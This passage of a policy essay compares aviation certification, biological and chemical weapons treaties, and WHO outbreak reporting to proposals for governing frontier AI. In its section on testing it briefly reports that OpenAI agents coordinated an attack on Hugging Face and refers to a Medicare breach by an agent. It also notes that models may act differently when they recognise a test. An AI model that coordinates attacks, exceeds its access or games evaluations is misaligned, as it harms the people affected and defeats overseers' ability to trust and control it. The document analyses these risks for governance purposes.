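The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, but left it out of the pilots' manual. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

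The FAA lacks the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so American law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. According to the US transportation department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. Boeing made the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Regulators abroad had largely accepted the FAA's findings.

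After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. Its own analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX or closed their airspace to it in this order:

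| Date in March 2019 | Regulators |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and others |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 11 March the FAA was still telling other regulators that the MAX was airworthy. It wanted evidence that the two crashes had a common cause, and it grounded the aircraft once satellite data and wreckage provided some. China grounded the MAX before anyone had read the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders, because two almost new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. China may have had mixed motives, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. But if its suspicion had been wrong, the grounding would have done little harm beyond some cancelled flights.

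The certifying state knew the most about the MAX, but it also had the most reason to delay grounding it, because that meant doubting its own certificate and hurting a major exporter. The case therefore supports letting other countries reject a certificate, and suggests that they need their own experts. EASA examined the redesigned aircraft itself and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not fly it commercially again until January 2023. However, no foreign regulator had stopped the aircraft before people died, and the power to reject a certificate is of little use if the first failure is a catastrophe.

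A country that relied on an American certificate for a frontier AI model would be in a similar position. The certifying government would benefit from the developer's success, and the developer would know far more about the model than any regulator.

### Why testing alone cannot prove safety

Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show this by flying the aircraft and waiting. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). If it does run for n hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

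e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To bring this bound down to one in a billion, n must be 3 billion hours without such a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to fly that long. If the average airline flight lasts two hours, all the world's scheduled flights together would need about 40 years.

Engineers therefore combine tests with an analysis of the design. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate the manufacturer can measure, and the aircraft needs only one of its two sensors to fly safely. If the sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers also know how metal weakens under repeated stress, so they can predict how a wing will behave under loads they have not tried.

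These arguments depend on their assumptions. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a second sensor gave no protection. Boeing had not classed a false activation as catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to recognise and correct it within seconds.

The formula also works for AI agents, with runs in place of hours. To show with 95% confidence that an agent commits a serious breach no more than once in a million runs, a developer needs 3 million runs without one. If testers find one breach, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs. Testing at this scale is feasible because agents can run in parallel, and OpenAI's review covered billions of past runs.

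Making the runs count as evidence is harder. They must resemble real use, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The runs must also be independent. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face, so a test that treated them as separate trials would have been misleading. The tally also restarts when the developer releases a new model, unless someone can show that the old results still apply.

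One breach in a million runs may also be far too many. An agent that performs a billion runs a year would commit 1,000 breaches a year, and if one breach in a thousand led to a disaster, there would be a disaster every year. To show that disasters happen no more than once a century, a developer would need 300 billion runs without one, which is 300 years of use at a billion runs a year.

Design analysis can close a gap of this size for an aircraft, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Conventional aircraft software is also easier to check than a frontier model, because its developers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A frontier model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can partly trace how these produce an answer, but not well enough to calculate how often the model will fail.

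### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) bases its proposal largely on ICAO and similar bodies for shipping and finance. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. National regulators would oversee the companies. In one version, they would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute, such as 10^24 FLOP, and the companies that train those models.

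Certified countries would enforce the standards by refusing imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. A stricter version would make these trade bans a condition of certification, so members would have to change their own laws to exempt a friendly country.

The proposal avoids one difficulty of an IAEA for AI, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter a leading company's laboratories. A small country without experts could ask the new organisation to monitor its companies. But Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, that powerful states' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and that the stricter version might collapse if a major market left. The proposal also leaves out military AI.

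A ban on uncertified AI would be harder to enforce than a ban on aircraft, because airport staff can see a banned aircraft land, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. Most countries would also lack the bargaining power that the United States had over Thailand, whose airlines needed American airports more than the United States needed Thai airlines. A small country that shut out American AI would mainly hurt its own businesses, so pressure on the United States or China would have to come from a market as large as the EU.

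### An FAA for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei proposes national regulation, though he wants democracies to coordinate their rules. He calls for third parties to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework at the same time. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

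The framework addresses the conflict of interest that the 737 MAX exposed. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer, and a public agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the highest-rated ones to developers. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator.

In another respect the framework is weaker than aviation law. A new airliner cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified it. Anthropic's framework would require regular independent evaluation, but not a certificate before every release. It gives legislators several options for the power to block models. An agency might be allowed to act only after finding a violation, such as an evaluator who had too little access or a report of significant catastrophic risk, and it might have to go to court. One option would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The framework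 still goes further than OpenAI's proposal of eight days earlier, under which an evaluator could not block a model, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

The framework would also leave out many near misses. Developers would report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the Medicare breach would probably not qualify, because nobody stole the model, nobody was hurt, and on the published evidence the agent did not deceive OpenAI to escape its controls. By contrast, Annex 13 covers serious incidents, which differ from accidents only in their result.

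### Objections and replies

Aviation regulators can specify what a safe aircraft must do, but there is no agreement on what makes an AI model safe enough. Anthropic admits that AI evaluation is a young discipline and that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Supporters of testing can reply that aviation did not begin with today's standards either, and that a regulator can test for a few specific dangers without defining safety in general. This is a good reason to begin testing, but not to place much confidence in a model that passes. Aviation also improved its standards by studying crashes, which would be an unacceptable way to learn about AI catastrophes.

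Attackers search for prompts that defeat an AI model's protections, whereas a sensor fails without anyone having looked for the situation that breaks it. If one prompt in a billion works, random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly. Aviation also faces deliberate attacks, such as hijackings, and deals with them through security rules such as locked cockpit doors. Anthropic similarly proposes regular simulated attacks on a developer's defences. New attacks will still appear after a regulator approves a model, so the regulator would need to keep testing it and be able to withdraw approval.

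David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic. He also predicts long queues for approval and an advantage for China (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei replies that the rules he supports exempt smaller companies or less capable models. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework do this, so the charge about small rivals is weak. But capture can also mean that a regulator depends on the companies it oversees, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Revenue thresholds don't address that dependence, and independent funding and skilled public staff would help more.

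It is reasonable to worry that certification would delay AI releases. Boeing waited about five years for the 737 MAX's certificate after applying, while AI developers release new models every few months. But companies may face delays even without a formal system. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* calls this de facto licensing. With a published procedure, companies would at least know what they had to prove.

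Kahn points out that Chinese rules on data labelling and AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. But such rules don't delay the release of a dangerous model, so Kahn's point is only a partial answer to Sacks. If China did not adopt similar tests, the disadvantage to American developers would depend on how long the tests took.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for certification. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX within three days because a few dozen airlines operated it and anyone could see whether they obeyed. No regulator could ground a published model. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. The obvious rule would require stricter tests before publication, including attempts to strip out the model's protections, because the regulator could not withdraw the model afterwards. That rule would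 bind only developers in countries that adopted it. Other governments could forbid their companies to use an uncertified model, but a criminal could still download it.

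## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

Anyone with one copy of an open-weight model can make more, and the same is true of a germ. Governments still agreed to ban germ weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped to draft it, secretly broke it from the start.

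### A ban defined by purpose

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons designed to deliver such agents. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war. Because the convention doesn't list specific agents, it covers organisms that did not exist when it opened for signature in 1972, including any that an AI system designs. Each member must also prevent such work on its own territory, so governments already have a duty to stop a private group from making a biological weapon, with or without AI.

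It is hard to tell by inspection what a biological plant is for. A vaccine plant grows bacteria in tanks of nutrient broth, then kills or weakens them, and a weapons plant could use the same tanks. Lewis (2026) points out in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that brewing equipment would also work. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, governments are wary of letting outsiders into their laboratories because weapons work can look like legitimate research, visitors might see valuable technology, and staff can clean a site quickly.

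Counting material is less useful for bacteria than for plutonium. Plutonium does not multiply, so the IAEA can treat 8 kg as a significant quantity. But a small, legal sample of bacteria can be grown into a large stock, and comparing what entered and left a facility would not reveal it.

A large programme still leaves traces. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told UN inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors built their case from purchase records. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. The inspectors needed four years to get this admission, even with powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

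### Sverdlovsk

In 1973, a year after signing the Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that developed biological weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the United States was cheating too. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union had no way to check this under the Convention.

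On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States voiced its suspicions the following March. Soviet doctors repeated the contaminated-meat explanation on a visit to America in 1988, and some Western scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the American government to give up germ weapons.

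The cover story was discredited after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson then took a team to the city to ask relatives where the victims had been on working days in early April. The team published its results in *Science* in 1994. Most victims had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

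Members that suspect a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and the United States never lodged a complaint. No member used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes. The Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation.

The Soviet programme survived until defectors exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment, such as chambers for testing explosions, that made little sense for civilian work. They left convinced that the programme was offensive but could not prove it. Later visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

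### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

From 1995 the Convention's members negotiated a protocol to add inspections. The 2001 draft would have required them to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random, and a member could have requested an investigation of another member. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft even with changes, and the talks stopped.

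The American government doubted that inspectors would catch anyone, since a cheating state was unlikely to declare its weapons plant. It had some evidence from a secret Pentagon experiment called Project Bacchus, in which a small team built a working germ plant in Nevada from equipment on the open market, apparently without attracting attention. Supporters replied that inspections could be useful without catching every cheat. A state would have to keep a false story consistent across its records, staff and buildings, and the visits of 1991 had shown how difficult that was. Some also complained that American negotiators had insisted on weaker inspections and then rejected the draft because it was too weak.

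Drug companies feared that inspectors would take their trade secrets, since a swab from a tank could pick up the organism that made a product valuable. A visitor to an AI developer might similarly leave with a copy of its model. The Pentagon also worried that visits to biodefence laboratories would reveal gaps in American defences. Supporters of inspections pointed to "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment or restrict sampling but must then find another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Inspectors had worked under such rules at chemical plants since 1997.

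Another American concern was that a clean inspection report might give governments false confidence. Iraq's clean nuclear record before 1991 shows that the danger is real. But governments can keep gathering intelligence while accepting inspections, and the West had missed the scale of the Soviet programme before Pasechnik defected, even though there were no inspections to give it false confidence.

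The objection about detection was sound for a small laboratory but much weaker for a program the size of Biopreparat. The United States also gave up a way of reassuring others about its own work. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed Project Bacchus and a CIA project that had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered this defensive research, but some arms control experts thought the bomb violated the Convention. Declarations would not have settled the disagreement, but they could have let other members ask about the work before it became public.

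### What chemical inspectors can do

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, but it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
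| Declarations | Annual forms, which only about half of members submit | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Suspected violation | Complaint to the Security Council | Any member can demand an inspection |
| Permanent staff | About four | About 500 |

OPCW inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy the two largest declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and the United States finished in July 2023. They also visit about 200 industrial sites in a normal year. A member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The accused government cannot refuse, though it can manage the inspectors' access and may keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. The OPCW's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority.

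No government has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might have to reveal how it knew where to send them. The OPCW has also been much better at checking what states declare than at finding what they hide. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent against a former spy in England.

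Chemical weapons were easier to inspect for than biological weapons because armies need tonnes of them to affect a battle, and stocks of that size take up space. The American chemical industry had also helped design the inspections and supported the chemical treaty, whereas the drug industry was suspicious of the biological protocol.

### The working group in 2026

The Convention's members set up a working group in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening it, including verification. The group must report to a review conference in 2027, and it decides by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of the August talks. Under the draft report, one new body would review new science, another would promote cooperation, and a further working group would discuss verification. The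 United States has questioned whether any of that group's proposals could be legally binding.

CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text at least informally by the end of the August session. But any member can still reopen agreed passages if the whole report fails, and on the first day of the session some delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over export controls, which some states see as a barrier to peaceful science and others as a protection against weapons. The last five days of talks are scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".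 Even if the talks succeed, members will have agreed to discuss verification again, 25 years after the protocol collapsed.

### The AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised the diplomats who work on verification, which the United States had resisted for two decades.

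The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a veteran observer of the Convention's meetings, reports that the White House published no plan and that the United States submitted no paper on the idea to the working group that December. The United States instead held a lunchtime event, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual forms, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. No official proposal appears to have followed in 2026. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*, citing The Washington Post, reports that Trump had meanwhile cut the White House's biosecurity staff, which numbered as many as 30 under President Biden, until at times nobody worked on biosecurity full-time.

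Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that AI software could compare members' declarations with publications and commercial data in many languages, without anyone entering a laboratory. This might reveal, for example, that a country's purchases do not match the research it reports. But the article argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to. If the software flagged a possible violation, someone would still have to visit the site, and members would have to trust whoever built the software.

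### Controlling dangerous research

Scientists have also tried to limit risks themselves. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for experiments they judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976.

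Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, are cautious about the common use of Asilomar as a model for AI. They argue that professional pressure works when scientists agree on the goal and neither profit nor national security outweighs it. A 2017 meeting on AI at the same site produced principles but no concrete measures. The original Asilomar conference also left weapons off its agenda, so it did nothing about Biopreparat.

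Laboratories now sort their work into four biosafety levels. Anthropic borrowed the idea for the AI Safety Levels it published in 2023:

| Level | Biosafety | Anthropic's 2023 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms not known to make healthy adults ill | Models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help to an attacker |
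| 3 | Germs that can kill if inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
| 4 | Deadly germs, often with no treatment, such as Ebola | Not yet defined |

In both schemes, precautions become stricter as the danger rises. But a laboratory usually knows what a germ can do before ordering a sample, while an AI developer can test a model only after building it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic also wrote its own levels and can change them, whereas a publicly funded laboratory cannot choose its biosafety rules.

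Good rules do not prevent every mistake. In 2004 researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, probably because colleagues had failed to kill the virus properly before moving it to a less secure laboratory. Nine people fell ill and one died.

DNA order screening is meant to keep dangerous material from reaching the wrong laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, an expert reviews the order. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) groups screening with controls on AI models and biological data as means of prevention.

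Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to use only suppliers that screen. Trump ordered a revision of that policy in May 2025, but the 90-day deadline passed without a revision. In June 2026 scientists and AI company executives signed an open letter asking for stricter controls, according to Enikos.gr, a Greek news site relaying a *New York Times* report. AI also makes screening harder. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software failed to recognise them. The software's makers issued a fix, but the updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

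### What carries over to AI

A ban on AI "for hostile purposes" would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, because inspectors could not tell by examining a model whether its owner meant to fix software flaws or exploit them. Like a germ, a trained model is easy to hide, and the knowledge behind it spreads through publications and people.

At present, however, nobody can train a frontier model in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and a large data centre is much easier to find than Project Bacchus was. An agreement on AI could therefore limit large training runs whatever their purpose, an option the Convention's drafters lacked. This advantage ends once a model has been trained, because inspectors looking for copies of it face a problem closer to that of finding biological weapons.

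AI may also let outsiders see biological work in a way the Convention never did. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Enikos.gr reports that some of the requests apparently came from foreign state laboratories. But AI companies cannot see the requests a state makes to open-weight models on its own computers, and a blocked request may have come from someone working on a vaccine rather than a weapon. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, told *The New York Times* that today's chatbots add relatively little to the biological risk, but that models trained directly on genetic data could change this.

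### Do great powers give up only what they can replace?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager see no clear case of great powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They point out that even the Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that could infect the side using them and were a weaker deterrent than nuclear weapons. They add that members accepted a treaty without inspections because cheating did not seem a critical threat. Similarly, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned weapons in orbit that few planners wanted. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences once they began to look feasible.

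Other treaties mostly fit the argument made by Emery-Xu and colleagues. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km, under strict inspection, but both kept missiles on ships and aircraft. The best counterexample is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The leading naval powers stopped building battleships for ten years, with few exceptions, while most admirals still thought battleships decided wars. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that the treaty capped fleets without abolishing them, and that it lapsed in 1936 after Japan pulled out.

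Their conclusion that no treaty offers a precedent for verified limits on major powers is less convincing. The United States and Russia admitted international inspectors to their chemical weapons sites for years, and the paper's own chart lists the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for international verification. This example is still consistent with the claim about substitutes, because both countries had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces.

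The claim is also hard to disprove, because in hindsight almost any weapon has something that might count as a substitute. It is fairer to test the claim on negotiations whose outcome is still open. In November 2026 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, while at least 50 countries wanted a timetable for negotiating them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The American and Russian positions are what we would expect if the claim were true.

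A state may break its promise to give up a weapon even if it has a substitute. The Soviet Union had as good a substitute for biological weapons as the United States did, but it still built Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program.

On this evidence a general halt looks unlikely, because no other technology can do everything that frontier AI might do for an army or an economy. A narrower limit, on systems that their owners cannot control, has better prospects. Such a system resembles a germ weapon that may infect its own side, and a less capable but controllable system would be an obvious substitute. Governments would first have to believe that the more capable system was likely to escape their control. Lewis argues that any agreement on AI needs such a shared sense of danger, and he does not think the United States, China and Russia have one yet.

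## The International Health Regulations: reporting outbreaks to other states

Most outbreaks are natural, so a ban on biological weapons does not prevent them. Other countries need early warning, and the International Health Regulations require governments to give it. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers these binding rules. They took their present form after China was slow to report SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease.

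### SARS and the old rules

The first known SARS patient fell ill in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. China sent the WHO its first report, of 305 cases and five deaths, on 11 February 2003, after rumours of a strange pneumonia had reached the organisation. Ten days later a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong and infected other guests, who took the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

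In April a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing had far more SARS cases than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised its count for the city from 37 to 339 and dismissed the mayor and the health minister. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers contained it that July.

China had not broken the Regulations then in force, which dated from 1969 and by 2003 covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 the WHO's members adopted new Regulations, which took effect in 2007. These apply to any event that might endanger health in other countries, including a previously unknown disease.

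### How a report reaches the WHO

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the report of an inquiry that the WHO's members requested, summarises the main deadlines. The procedure has five steps:

1. Doctors or local officials who notice more illness or deaths than expected report this to higher authorities immediately.
2. The national authorities assess an urgent event within 48 hours. They ask whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade.
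3. If at least two of the answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of SARS, smallpox, polio or a new type of human influenza always counts.
4. The WHO can also use unofficial sources, such as news reports or a tip from another country. It then asks the government concerned to confirm the report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows when the danger justifies it.
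5. The WHO's director-general consults an emergency committee of outside experts, and the affected government may put its case to them. The director-general then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and recommends measures, which governments are free to ignore.

As with the nuclear notification treaty, the state where an event happens judges whether it is serious enough to report. But the WHO can ask the state about any event covered in a newspaper, without waiting for that judgement.

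The Regulations provide for no inspections and no penalties. Governments grade their own readiness each year, and outside experts assess it only by invitation. The 48 hours start only when the national authorities hear of an event, so a mayor who doesn't report one can delay the whole procedure.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

In late December 2019 doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases and sent samples to laboratories, which found signs of a virus resembling SARS. On 30 December the city's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals. The WHO learned of the outbreak the next day by three routes, none of which was a notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency had seen media reports and emailed to ask about them. A website that tracks outbreaks had published a machine translation of a Chinese news story. The WHO's own office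 in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission.

On 3 January the WHO formally asked China for confirmation, and Chinese officials briefed it the same day on 44 cases. The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. So its right to use unofficial sources worked well, and China answered the formal request on time.

However, the WHO depended on China for the most important facts. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by 2 January, but no complete sequence became public until 11 January. Chinese experts did not publicly confirm that the virus was passing between people until 20 January, although the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later found that there had been signs by the end of December that this was likely. The WHO reached an agreement on 15 January to visit Wuhan, and its first team arrived on 20 January.

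The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, after a second meeting. Reported cases in China rose from 830 on 23 January to 20,471 on 4 February, doubling about every 2.6 days, although wider testing explains part of the rise. At that rate, cases grew roughly eightfold during the eight-day wait.

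The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It also thought the WHO should have advised countries to assume the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise. It partly blamed the Regulations, calling them "a conservative instrument" that slowed action. The panel admitted that it was judging in hindsight, and it could not compel any government to hand over documents.

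A faster alarm might not have achieved much by itself. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" because most governments did little after the declaration. Many acted only after the WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal meaning in the Regulations. By then, 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases.

### Omicron

South Africa followed the Regulations when it reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, about two weeks after the earliest known sample was taken. Its scientists announced the discovery the next day. That evening, before the WHO had named the variant Omicron, Britain said it would stop flights from six countries in southern Africa. The European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too.

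South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Tourists cancelled their bookings, and scientists warned that the loss of flights could delay deliveries of the chemicals they needed to keep tracking the virus.

The governments that imposed the bans had a reasonable motive, because they did not know how severe the new variant was and even a few extra days could help them give more people boosters. But Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported it. The bans therefore applied to the region that had found the variant, while people were already carrying it elsewhere. When the United States lifted its ban on 31 December, Omicron was causing most new infections there.

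Under the Regulations, a government that blocks travel from a country that has reported an outbreak must have scientific grounds and must give them to the WHO within 48 hours. It faces no penalty if the grounds are poor. The Regulations therefore don't protect a government that reports an outbreak from unjustified travel bans, and they also set no penalty for hiding an outbreak.

### When reporting pays

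A government can be tempted to hide an outbreak, as it can a nuclear accident, but an outbreak may also die out before anyone abroad notices. Suppose the government will lose 40 from other countries' restrictions if it reports now. If it keeps quiet and foreigners find out later, it faces the same restrictions and loses another 20 through damaged trust and a larger epidemic at home, for a total loss of 60.

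Let C be the cost that others impose on a country that reports, F the cost of being found out later, and p the chance of being found out. Reporting pays only if

C < pF

If the government in the example thinks there is an even chance that the outbreak will die out, it loses only 30 on average by keeping quiet, so it waits. It reports only if p is above two thirds. This calculation does not include the lives lost in other countries.

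For South Africa p was close to 1, because any country that sequenced the variant would soon have recognised it as new. Its scientists may not have made this calculation, and many probably thought that publishing was simply their job. In December 2019, officials in Wuhan could still hope that closing one market would end the outbreak. A local official's calculation may also differ from his country's, because he takes the blame for bad news while the benefits of an early warning go mostly to other people.

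Compensation or penalties could make reporting more attractive. If a fund paid 15 to any country that reported promptly, C would fall to 25 and reporting would be the better choice once p exceeded 42%. If a penalty instead raised F to 80, the threshold would be 50%. Governments have not accepted penalties, so lowering C is the more realistic option.

But lowering C conflicts with the panel's advice to act early. If governments respond to each report with immediate precautions, the next country with an outbreak has more reason not to report it. Testing and isolating travellers would hurt the reporting country less than a ban on flights, and could still slow the disease.

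### The 2024 amendments and the American departure

The WHO's members adopted amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and these entered into force on 19 September 2025. Phelan and Gostin (2025) call them the most significant reform since the response to SARS. The amended text, published by the Council of the EU, keeps the 24-hour deadline for notification. The main changes concern what happens after a report.

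The WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). This gives legal meaning to the word "pandemic", which finally moved governments to act in March 2020, but it may also make an ordinary emergency easier to ignore. Shideed and Barragán Montes, in *Update from the World Health Organization*, list other changes, including a mechanism to coordinate funding and a committee of member states that oversees implementation but can only advise, not punish. The director-general also has a role in arranging talks between countries about travel restrictions. These talks could help a country in South Africa's position argue against a ban, but other countries don't have to lift it.

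Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not opt out in time. According to Shideed and Barragán Montes, the 2024 amendments apply to 184 of the 197 parties. Canada has since accepted them, which leaves twelve parties outside, including the United States, Brazil, Italy, Israel, Iran and New Zealand. Their reasons for staying out were not all the same. In *NZ’s rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'*, McLennan (2026) reports that New Zealand's health minister said the country had not completed its domestic procedures, while its foreign minister gave a different explanation.

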